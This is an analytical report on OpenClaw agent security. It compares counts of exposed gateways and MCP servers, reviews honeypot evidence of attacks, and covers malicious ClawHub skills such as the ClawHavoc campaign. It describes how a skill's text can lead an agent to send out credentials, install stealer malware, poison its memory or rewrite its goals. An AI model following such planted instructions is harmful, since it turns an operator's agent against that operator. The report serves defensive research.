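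Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many OpenClaw gateways were open. Censys found that most OpenClaw panels still required a token. According to the website HackingPassion, Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels in January, eight of which were completely open. Eight is a minimum unless O'Reilly tested every panel. Hive Security puts the share without authentication at 93%, which is hard to reconcile with Censys's finding.

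Surveys can overstate how many systems lack authentication if they look for the login in the wrong place. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server requires before it sends a page. OpenClaw sends its panel first and requires the token afterwards, so this method would count a locked OpenClaw gateway as having no gate.

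A gateway that requires a token may still be easy to get into. Cruz set the token to the single letter "a", and OpenClaw accepted it.

### The OpenClaw figures in order

SecurityScorecard released its first figures on February 9 and soon replaced them with newer ones from a dashboard it updates every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* records the first figures. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports a much higher total from a few days later.

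Other counts used different methods. Cheek (2026), in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, searched Shodan for machines with port 18789 open, whatever program was using it. The security blog CyberDesserts queried Censys's database for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* both cite a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard.

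The July figure in the table is an upper limit. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 servers running the automation tool n8n, more than twice as many as ran OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's count must have been below 57,000.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Panels with one of the two older titles |
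| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,590 | Matches by title, on any port |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on port 18789, added up over daily scans |
| February 9 | Infosecurity Magazine | 28,663 | Addresses in SecurityScorecard's scan |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances matched by icon |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 | Addresses |
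| By February 12 | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | Instances, according to SecurityScorecard |
| February 18 | Cheek | Over 312,000 | Machines with port 18789 open |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that Censys labelled OpenClaw, on four ports |
| July | Hinton | Under 57,000 | Servers, worked out from the n8n count |
| Not dated | AI Insight Log | 250,586 | Records on the public list |
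| Not dated, but later | fanweixiao | 605,904 | Records on the public list |

Most of the apparent growth in SecurityScorecard's count of exposed systems came from a change in search method. The company wrote that it watched the number grow "in real-time" from 24,034 to 40,214 during 24 hours of research, but it got the first figure by searching by title and the second by searching by icon. At the end of the research, a title search still found only 23,505.

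SecurityScorecard's count of instances more than tripled to 135,000, while the number of addresses rose by about half. It found 1.4 instances per address on the first day and 3.1 later, if the later totals of 135,000 instances and 42,900 addresses date from about the same time. One machine can produce several entries, for example when a gateway answers on port 18789 and a reverse proxy shows the same panel on port 443, so repeat entries probably account for much of the increase.

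The icon results in SecurityScorecard's report are hard to reconcile. The report gives over 40,000 matches, then 4,574 addresses after removing duplicates, and elsewhere 1,644 addresses. Its counts by hosting company for the 4,574 addresses add up to 7,122. An address normally belongs to one network at a time, so some addresses must be counted more than once.

### How many were vulnerable

On February 9, SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the machine. That is 32% of 40,214 instances or 45% of 28,663 addresses. Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE both reported 63%, which would require a total of about 20,300. SecurityScorecard published no such total. The company may have divided by only the instances whose version it could read, but *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* rated the figure unverifiable.

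Within the week, the company gave 35.4% instead, in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. That figure can be checked, because 15,200 flagged instances divided by 42,900 addresses is 35.4%. The same calculation gives a first-day share of 45%, so the press figure was about 18 percentage points too high.

The true share of outdated installations may still have been higher than 35%. The project took its current name at about the same time as it released version 2026.1.29, which fixed the flaws the company cited. Nearly all of the 78% of panels with an older name were therefore probably running a version without the fixes.

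Calling all 12,812 instances "exploitable" was too strong, because an outdated version does not necessarily let anyone who reaches the port take over the machine. Of the three flaws SecurityScorecard cited, CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to open a malicious link, CVE-2026-25157 requires a crafted project path in the macOS app, and CVE-2026-24763 allows escape from a Docker sandbox.

Hunt.io went further and called all its matches vulnerable. It described CVE-2026-25253 as an unprotected address from which anyone could download the stored keys, which does not match the published advisory. It also mistook the project's two earlier names for rival versions. Its total is still useful as a count of page titles, but not of vulnerable machines.

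### What inflates the counts and what they miss

The public list has the highest figures and the least visible method. ClawHub's *Exposure Sentinel*, the page for a skill that looks up addresses on the list, describes 3,357 pages of 100 records each. Some addresses are partly masked, so outsiders can't remove duplicates among them. Each record has an activity status, which suggests that the list keeps installations after they go offline. If so, its total can only rise. The list's 605,904 records are over ten times Censys' July count, and it is safer to read them as records collected over time than as agents online at once.

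Changing addresses also inflate any cumulative count. When someone deletes a rented server and sets up another, the new one usually has a different address, so a scanner that adds up its daily results counts the same operator twice. Bitsight's total of 30,000 covers 13 days and may include many such duplicates.

Some matches are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. *Clawdbot Gateway Honeypot* (2026) describes a ready-made honeypot that imitates the gateway's protocol and web files, so a scan could easily count it as the real program. SecurityScorecard wrote that the instances it found were not "test instances or honeypots", but a matching icon isn't enough evidence for that.

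A search by port alone is weaker still, because other software can use port 18789. In one article, Cheek, who works for the security company Flare, gives both "over 30,000 exposed instances" and over 312,000 with the port open. Only the lower figure is a plausible count of OpenClaw instances. Some early evidence was wrong. Cruz found that a widely shared map of OpenClaw instances actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

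Scans also miss many agents. They can't reach an agent on a laptop behind a home router, or one that its owner connects to only through a VPN. Other operators use Cloudflare's tunnel service, which accepts connections at Cloudflare's addresses and forwards them. Censys warned that this may skew its data on where OpenClaw runs. A scanner may also need a server's name, not just its address, as it did for 38.5% of the MCP services that Censys found. Most of these hidden agents are safer from strangers on the internet, but malicious web pages and chat messages can still reach some of them.

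CyberDesserts argues that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March as operators reacted to the warnings. It gets this figure by comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys' 63,070, a poor comparison because the companies count differently and the Censys query covered only four ports. Censys' own figures nearly tripled between January and March, then fell by about a tenth or more by July. Censys also changed its methods, so exposure could have peaked in February, but nobody has shown that it did.

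The evidence from February supports an estimate of tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw instances. The title searches and the counts by address fall between about 17,000 and 43,000, a fairly narrow range for a program spreading so quickly. Claims of hundreds of thousands depend on counting open ports or repeat entries, or on a list that outsiders cannot check.

### MCP servers and other AI software

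The security company Knostic made an earlier count of MCP servers in 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that Knostic identified 1,862 servers using more than 100 Shodan search filters for signs such as the protocol's message format and common paths like "/mcp". Researchers then requested a list of tools from 119 of the servers, and all 119 returned one without requiring a login.

If the 119 were a random sample, probably less than 3% of the 1,862 servers required a login. The result doesn't apply to MCP servers in general, because Knostic mapped servers that answered an opening message without a login. Its sample would therefore have missed most servers that required one.

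By April 28, 2026, Censys had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses. It notes that its scanner could not have listed their tools if they had enforced the protocol's optional login. The figure is therefore a better count of open servers than any of the OpenClaw totals, although some tools may still require a separate key. The share of all MCP servers that are open is unknown.

The increase from 1,862 to 12,520 does not reliably measure growth either. Censys counted 12,520 servers only four days after it began scanning for MCP, and by May 6, eight days later, its total had passed 21,000. The number of servers is unlikely to have grown by two thirds in that time, so the scanner was probably still finding servers that already existed.

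Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools. It found 1,056 that offered database queries and 687 that offered control of the system, including about 90 tools with names like "run_command" or "shell_exec". One server, linked to a personal laptop, advertised a command shell and access to the clipboard. Censys did not run any of the tools, so it does not know how many work. A server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" appeared on 18 machines with what looked like API keys. Censys judged that it was most likely a decoy or a test.

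Censys also tracks a broader set of AI software that includes agents, model servers and databases. Its *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reported over 294,000 addresses running one of 43 tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. According to Hinton's summary of the final report, the total for July 2026 is 267,915 servers, up 63% from 164,088. The final totals are lower, but both versions show growth of just over 60%, so Censys probably narrowed its definition or removed false matches for both dates. Over the same nine months, the number of exposed Langflow servers grew by 169%, and the number of exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled.

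Censys could read the version on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That is 76,991 servers, about two thirds of all the n8n servers it found. This reporting is clearer than the 63% figure for OpenClaw, which lacked both a denominator and a count of the servers that could not be assessed. Censys also notes that exposure alone does not prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

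### Evidence of abuse

Attackers were looking for OpenClaw within days after it suddenly became popular. Fogel and Cohen put a decoy gateway on port 18789 in January and received the first probes within minutes. In a passage that Cruz quotes, they say attackers ignored the language model and connected directly to the gateway's API, where they tried to bypass the login, switch to an older version of the protocol and run commands. Every method the attackers called exists in OpenClaw's code, so whoever wrote the attacks had probably read the code.

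There was little interest elsewhere. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)*, a report from a decoy login page, lists five events, all generic probes with no password attempts. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) saw searches for "openclaw" and other AI names begin on March 10, apparently all from one address. On March 31 the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. CyberDesserts, which reports these figures, acknowledges that other programs use the port, so the probes may not have been aimed at OpenClaw.

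Confirmed break-ins through exposed OpenClaw gateways are much harder to find. MITRE describes a real one, but the intruder was a researcher. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breaches on the first day and 53,300 in a later version of its report. According to its methods, a link means that the hosting organisation has appeared in breach records, so a customer of a large cloud company could be on the list because of a breach that had nothing to do with OpenClaw. SiliconANGLE, however, took the 549 as a sign that some of the systems had already been compromised.

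Cheek writes of "confirmed malicious activity", including the theft of API keys, but the campaigns Cheek describes in detail spread through malicious add-ons. Cheek's evidence on exposed panels is the port count and other researchers' decoys. Claw Times describes a criminal's offer to sell access to a chief executive's computer, along with everything the executive had told an OpenClaw assistant. The offer shows that such an assistant's files are valuable to a thief, but it isn't evidence that the thief got in through an exposed gateway.

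The largest claim comes from DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, matched the addresses of OpenClaw instances with visitors to its customers' websites. It found that the instances were copying prices and product listings, and sometimes trying to take over accounts. It concluded that criminals had hijacked the servers. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner had predicted in February that somebody would try to build such a botnet.

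The match shows that machines with OpenClaw sent hostile traffic, but their owners may have sent it themselves. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a large campaign of break-ins and credential theft. DataDome notes that cheap OpenClaw servers appeal to attackers who want disposable machines. Without evidence from inside the servers, the company can't tell a hijacked agent from one an attacker installed.

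The evidence for MCP servers is better and shows a change over less than a year. For *Deploying MCP Honeypots*, GreyNoise set up three kinds of decoy in late 2025: one without a login, one that required a key, and one with a key left in view. Scanners found all of them within days, but GreyNoise saw no attacks specific to MCP. In the first full week of January 2026, GreyNoise recorded attempts to inject commands into MCP servers, according to OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026). By the end of that month, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that researchers observed while studying the resale of stolen AI access, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

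In July, *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined two weeks of logs from a small web server that had never run MCP. Forty-nine addresses had sent it correctly formed MCP opening messages, and others had looked for the files where AI coding assistants store passwords. The scanner that requested PraisonAI's list of agents in May was also checking for targets without using them.

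OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises results from a decoy server that ran from May to July to record what attackers do after finding a working server. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them used MCP, and 24 went on to exploit the server. They ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched the store of secrets 248 times. Four tried to break out of the container. The attackers later used three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the account holder's expense. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

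Only 2.4% of the decoy's visitors attacked it, or roughly two a week. The decoy offered a shell and secrets to anyone who connected, which made it more inviting than most real servers. Many of the servers that Censys found offer little worth stealing, but the result suggests that an intruder would arrive within weeks at those with a working command tool and no login.

CISA's catalogue includes exploited flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM, but it does not give the number of victims. Few cases of OpenClaw abuse have been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because an intruder who gives orders to an agent can look much like its owner in the logs. With so few confirmed cases, nobody can tell how many break-ins the tens of thousands of exposed instances have led to.

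## Skill marketplaces that publish without review

Installing a skill written by a stranger can give that stranger control of the agent, even if the operator keeps the gateway on loopback behind a strong token. The attack needs no open port because the operator or the agent downloads the skill's instructions from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. ClawHub published skills without review in its first weeks, and criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious ones within days of OpenClaw's sudden success.

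### What a skill contains and what it can do

According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, a skill's folder must contain a SKILL.md file and can hold any other files the author wants, up to 50 MB in total. SKILL.md opens with metadata that gives the skill's name, a short description and sometimes the programs and API keys it needs. The rest is ordinary text that tells the agent how to do something, such as fetching the day's tasks from a to-do service.

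To publish a skill, the author signs in with a GitHub account and uploads the skill's folder with one command. ClawHub stores it, gives it a version number and adds it to the search results. Installing a skill also takes one command. A person runs "openclaw skills install" with the skill's name, and OpenClaw copies the folder into the agent's workspace. An agent that can run commands can also install skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by a security company, describes an OpenClaw bot that regularly installed new ones.

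OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that when a session starts, the framework adds the name, description and file location of each available skill to the model's prompt. If a task matches a description, the agent can open that skill's SKILL.md, follow its instructions and run any scripts it mentions.

An installed skill acts with the agent's privileges. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) describes this as a grant of authority. Installing a skill lets its author direct an agent that already has a shell, files, network connections and credentials, though it opens no new access to the machine. An operator can limit which skills an agent sees, but OpenClaw warns that this does not limit what the agent can do in its shell. If the operator stores an API key for one skill, OpenClaw adds it to the host process's environment for the whole run, so a script from another skill may be able to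 read it. MITRE notes that skills can also write directly to the agent's long-term memory, so an instruction may remain after the operator deletes the skill.

Operators learn little about what a skill can do before they install it. A skill's author can list tools in its metadata, but the list does not restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands. Of the listings with readable metadata, only 12.7% listed any tools, and 59% of these lists understated what the skill's files could do.

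### How a skill differs from a software package

An ordinary package, such as a Python library, consists mainly of code, and a malicious one usually does its damage when a developer installs or loads it. A malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a user's request. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, explains that the skill's text can therefore present theft as part of the task. For example, the text can describe reading passwords as a step in setting up a login, or collecting files as a way to synchronise the agent's context.

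A skill can be harmful without containing any malicious code. One sentence telling the agent to attach the contents of a password file to a support request may be enough, if the agent has the tools and complies. Antivirus software that looks for known harmful code would find nothing to match. Some published skills worked mainly through text. *ClawdPwned*, an audit in a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, describes one called wake-up-skill that filled the agent's memory with content the attacker controlled. Two others in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's identity and goals.

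In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the open control panels in January, concludes that users can no longer check what they are about to run by reading it, because the outcome depends on how the model interprets the text.

Most of the malicious skills that criminals published were crude. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of 703 real malicious skills (86.3%) told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite that was ordinary malware. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. A careful reader would have caught these. Reading the file helps less when a skill fetches its instructions from the internet each time it runs, because its author can change them after the operator has checked the file. The security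 company Snyk (2026) found this pattern in 2.9% of ClawHub skills.

### What ClawHub asked of publishers

*ClawHub* (2026), OpenClaw's documentation from February 2, describes the marketplace as "open by default". Publishers needed a GitHub account at least one week old, a rule OpenClaw hoped would slow down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. The rule did not stop anyone who already had such an account or could wait a week. According to Snyk, there was no security review and no code signing, so users had no signature to check who made a skill or whether anyone had altered it.

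ClawHub relied on users to report bad skills after publication. According to The Hacker News, Steinberger added the reporting feature after malicious skills were discovered. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 active reports.

These limits suited a marketplace with an occasional bad listing. One account in the February campaign published 354 skills. At least 71 people would have had to file a total of 1,416 reports to hide them all, although a moderator could ban the account in one step. Because the threshold was low, four accounts could also hide a competitor's harmless skill, though they risked a ban for abusing reports.

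User feedback remained scarce as ClawHub grew. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings in March and 65,175 in June, when 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub is still "open to publishing", but there are more ways to hold, hide and remove listings.

### A harmless skill with 4,000 downloads

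In late January, O'Reilly tested how easily a stranger could win users' trust on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub, by publishing a skill named "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, a copy of MITRE's case record, when a user activated the skill, the agent read a second text file, rules/logic.md, which told it to contact a web server that O'Reilly had set up to record the requests. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that users then saw a message saying they had been "PWNED (harmlessly.)"

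O'Reilly then ran a script that repeatedly requested the skill's download address. ClawHub did not limit the requests or check whether they came from the same person, so the counter passed 4,000. MITRE says this happened within an hour. Because ClawHub used downloads in its ranking, the false count also made the skill easier to find. It reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

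The test showed that the counter recorded requests and that one person could produce thousands of them. It is weaker evidence that the high count persuaded people to install the skill, because O'Reilly did not publish the same skill with an honest count for comparison. Some of the developers may have installed it because they liked the name. O'Reilly's script produced nearly all of the 4,000 recorded requests, so that figure is not the number of people who were deceived.

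The same weakness, or a very similar one, was still there seven weeks later. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* reports that the security company Silverfort requested more than 20,000 downloads of its own test skill. Silverfort told ClawHub about the flaw on March 16, and the developers fixed it within a day. VPNCentral adds that an agent choosing its own skills could be misled by popularity just as a person could.

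Even an accurate download count would be weak evidence of safety. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found signs of malicious intent in 4.6% of skills in the least downloaded group and 2.0% of those in the most downloaded group. On skillsmp, which shows stars instead of downloads, the rate did not fall as popularity rose.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

On February 1, Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

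The attackers disguised their skills as tools that ClawHub's users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 disguised as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and 57 as YouTube utilities. Others offered stock prices, trading bots for the betting site Polymarket, automatic updates or links to Gmail and Google Calendar. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool.

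Someone who wanted video summaries might install one of the many copies of "youtube-summarize". The skill's documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program called openclaw-agent. On Windows, the user had to download a ZIP file from GitHub, open it with the password "openclaw" and run the program inside. The file had a password so that antivirus scanners could not inspect its contents.

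The instructions for Mac users were to copy a command from a code-sharing page and paste it into the Terminal. The command printed an official-looking web address as a distraction, while a part encoded to be unreadable at a glance fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded a program, removed the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files, and started the program. An agent with shell access could take these steps itself, and OpenClaw by default does not ask the owner to approve commands on the host.

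Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords from browsers and Apple's Keychain, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, SSH keys and personal documents. OpenSourceMalware thought the Mac program was probably a new strain of NovaStealer, but described much the same thefts. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

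Some of the six other malicious skills in Koi's audit were harder to spot. Two Polymarket tools worked as advertised, but a command around line 180 of the code gave the attacker a live shell on the user's machine whenever the user searched for a market. A weather skill named "rankaj" sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address. It needed no fake prerequisite, because the agent could already read the file.

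Publishing these skills took little effort. OpenSourceMalware traced 386 skills published between January 27 and February 2 to seven accounts. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of them, including 28 copies of the same "auto-updater" with different random endings on their names. The total apparently includes a Tesla skill that OpenSourceMalware's own list marks as not malicious, so it is partly based on who published the skills.

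Removal was slow and did not last. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake "clawhub" tool that had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it on February 2. ClawHub removed it the next day, but the same attacker published "clawdhub1" later that day. ClawHub added automated scanners in February, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

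### What the audits counted

Several groups audited ClawHub around the same time and published very different rates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports one of the largest totals, which came from the Chinese security company Antiy. The AI security company Lakera did a smaller, in-depth analysis. The table compares these audits with the later study by Pandey and colleagues.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Sample | Method | What it counted | Result |
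|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | An AI agent helped with the audit and a researcher checked every finding | Skills that install malware, open a back door or steal credentials | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | February 5 | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | Automated scanner | Skills with at least one "critical" issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | February 5 | The same 3,984 | People reviewed some of the flagged skills | Confirmed malicious skills | 76 (1.9%) |
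| *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | By February 5 | Not given | Antiy traced skills to twelve accounts | Malicious skills from those accounts | 1,184 |
| Koi | February 16 | Over 10,700 skills | Continued scanning | Malicious skills found since the start | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Not dated | 2,556 skills | Assessment against a standard list of risks in language model software | "Likely malicious" skills | 49 (1.9%) |
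| Lakera | Not dated | 4,310 collected, 221 examined in depth | Analysis of the 221 | Skills tied to ClawHavoc | 44 |
| Pandey and colleagues | July 28 to August 25 | 6,309 listings on ClawHub and skillsmp | An AI model read every file and scored each skill | Skills scored as suspicious or malicious | 338 (5.4%) |

ClawHavoc alone explains much of the difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi's rate would drop from 11.9% to 0.2%. The malicious skills that *ClawdPwned* names include several from the accounts behind the first, smaller wave, but none from hightower6eu. *ClawdPwned* may therefore have sampled ClawHub before that account's hundreds of uploads arrived, or after ClawHub deleted them. Counting copies also affects the rates. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time an attacker republished it under a new name or account, according to its longer *Technical Report* (2026).

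Some of the totals do not give a usable rate. Lakera's 44 skills are 1% of those it collected but 20% of the 221 it examined in depth, and Lakera does not explain how it chose those 221. Koi's 824 is a running total that includes skills ClawHub had already removed, so the malicious share of what ClawHub listed on February 16 was probably below 7.7%.

Antiy gave no sample size for its count of 1,184. The count is also higher than Koi's total from eleven days later, so the two companies probably counted differently, perhaps by including removed skills or separate versions.

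In Snyk's audit, a skill had a "critical" issue if the scanner detected manipulative instructions, malicious code or a suspicious download. The download check flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, far more than the other two checks, and it treats any GitHub release from an unfamiliar user as suspicious. An honest programmer's skill could therefore have a "critical" issue just because it requires a small tool from the programmer's own GitHub page.

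As evidence against false alarms, Snyk reports that its critical checks flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Those skills are popular and well kept, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms among thousands of obscure ones. Snyk also reports that the checks caught 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills, but this test is partly circular because people confirmed those skills from among the ones the scanner had flagged. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, since Snyk did not have time to review every flagged skill. Snyk's headline refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with a flaw of any severity, including an API key the author left in by accident.

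Careless skills are much more common than malicious ones. Among the 221 skills Lakera examined, 70.1% asked for broader access to online accounts than they needed, and 43.4% built shell commands in a way that could let an outsider insert their own. By June, one of ClawHub's scanners had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, according to Xiong and Zhang.

Two earlier studies by Liu and colleagues show how far the share of skills counted as malicious can fall when researchers confirm what the skills do. In the first, the researchers analysed 31,132 skills without running them. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of these had at least one vulnerability and about 5% looked malicious. In the second, the researchers collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 most suspicious in isolated containers and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. This is a minimum, because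 a malicious skill may do nothing during a short test and the researchers did not run the other skills.

Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, so some of the 338 may be harmless. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which security testers also use. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen unflagged skills in full and found none that were malicious, which suggests that at most about 2% of the unflagged skills are malicious.

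Koi's figure is the best evidence of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub at the height of the campaign, because it covers the whole marketplace and a person checked each finding. About one skill in eight was malicious on that day. The rate may not hold for ClawHub at other times, and it doesn't measure an operator's chance of infection, since many of the malicious skills were near-identical copies with few downloads.

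### Downloads and victims

The reported download counts are high enough to suggest the campaign reached real people. Lakera counted at least 12,559 downloads for its 44 skills, and OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 for hightower6eu's skills. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some downloads twice.

For most ClawHavoc skills, a download led to theft only if the user or agent also installed the fake prerequisite and the malware then ran and found something to steal. The download counts are also unreliable. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated their download numbers and ratings, as O'Reilly had done. Researchers who collect every skill on ClawHub may also add to the counts.

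Koi, Snyk, OpenSourceMalware and Lakera describe in detail what the malware could take, but none of them documents a victim or a stolen sum. Coinlive reports "actual asset losses" from the skill "What Would Elon Do?", but names nobody who lost money. It describes the skill as a Trojan that stole keys and wallets, which conflicts with O'Reilly's account of a harmless test.

Even so, there were probably real victims. One of the attackers' servers was still sending out commands when Koi contacted it. The malware works quietly, so someone who finds an empty wallet weeks later may never connect it to a YouTube skill. The number of victims is unknown and can't be determined from the download counts.

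### What other registries check

By June 2026, ClawHub ran automated checks on each skill before listing it in its catalogue, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Other marketplaces also rely mainly on software to check skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that skills.sh lists skills from authors' own Git repositories and uses several outside scanners, while SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 fixed rules. Skillsmp scans skills when a user installs them, according to its documentation.

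The marketplaces' scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. *Context Matters* notes that such high shares mean either a great deal of malware or many false alarms. These figures do not show which marketplace is safest, because a stricter scanner would mark more skills in the same collection as suspicious.

When the official MCP registry opened in September 2025, it instead required publishers to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name. The registry held only a description of each server and left scanning the code to the package registries that stored it. This ownership check makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but it would not have stopped hightower6eu from publishing malware under that name.

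## Scanning, review and signing of marketplace skills

The MCP registry's ownership check establishes who controls the account behind a server. Someone installing a skill also needs to know what its files and instructions would do, and whether they have changed since the last review. Marketplaces can use five safeguards that check different things.

| Safeguard | How it works | Question it answers | A harmful skill that could still pass |
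|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Software compares the files with known malicious programs and web addresses | Does it match known harm? | One with a program that no antivirus company has seen |
| Language-model analysis | A model reads the instructions and scripts | Do the instructions look harmful? | One whose harmful step looks like a normal part of the task |
| Human review | A person reads the skill and may run it | Does it do what it says? | One that changes after the review |
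| Signing | The publisher or marketplace adds a cryptographic signature, which software checks at installation | Who published it, and has it changed? | Malware that its own author signed |
| Declared permissions | The author lists the files, accounts and commands the skill needs | What may it touch? | A mail skill that misuses the mailbox it needs |

To sign a skill, the publisher hashes its files and uses a private key to produce a signature for the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. This check is useful if the operator already has a reason to trust the signer. The account hightower6eu could have validly signed everything it uploaded.

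In June 2026, ClawHub did not yet sign skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a paper by OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA staff, shows signing as the last step of the marketplace's pipeline but labels it "proposed, not yet implemented". A listing's name was also weak evidence of who had published it. That month, outsiders were found to be using official-looking name prefixes, a practice Underhill (2026) calls scope squatting in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written Chinese news brief, counts 23 listings whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". It reports no evidence of malicious code in them, and ClawHub removed them within two days of the disclosure.

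Declared permissions protect an operator only if the agent framework enforces them, and the tool lists in skills do not restrict anything. ClawHub instead compares the declarations with what the skill's files do, though there is often little to compare. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that many of ClawHub's software-engineering skills lacked clear limits in their instructions or reasonable permission requirements.

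### What ClawHub added after February

In February 2026, soon after the first audits, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about seventy antivirus engines. OpenClaw says that ClawHub packs each new skill into a ZIP file and computes its hash. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the whole package to VirusTotal, where Code Insight, a tool built on Google's Gemini model, summarises what the instructions and code do.

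ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, added warnings to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that the maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a well-hidden malicious instruction might get through.

ClawHub's reviewer, ClawScan, began as OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a prompt to look for a standard list of agent risks. In an early review, dated February 11 by ClawHub (2026), it labelled a guide to securing an OpenClaw gateway "suspicious". The guide matched its stated purpose, but it told readers to run install scripts from other sources and change their system. These instructions justify a careful reading, but they are also common in legitimate software.

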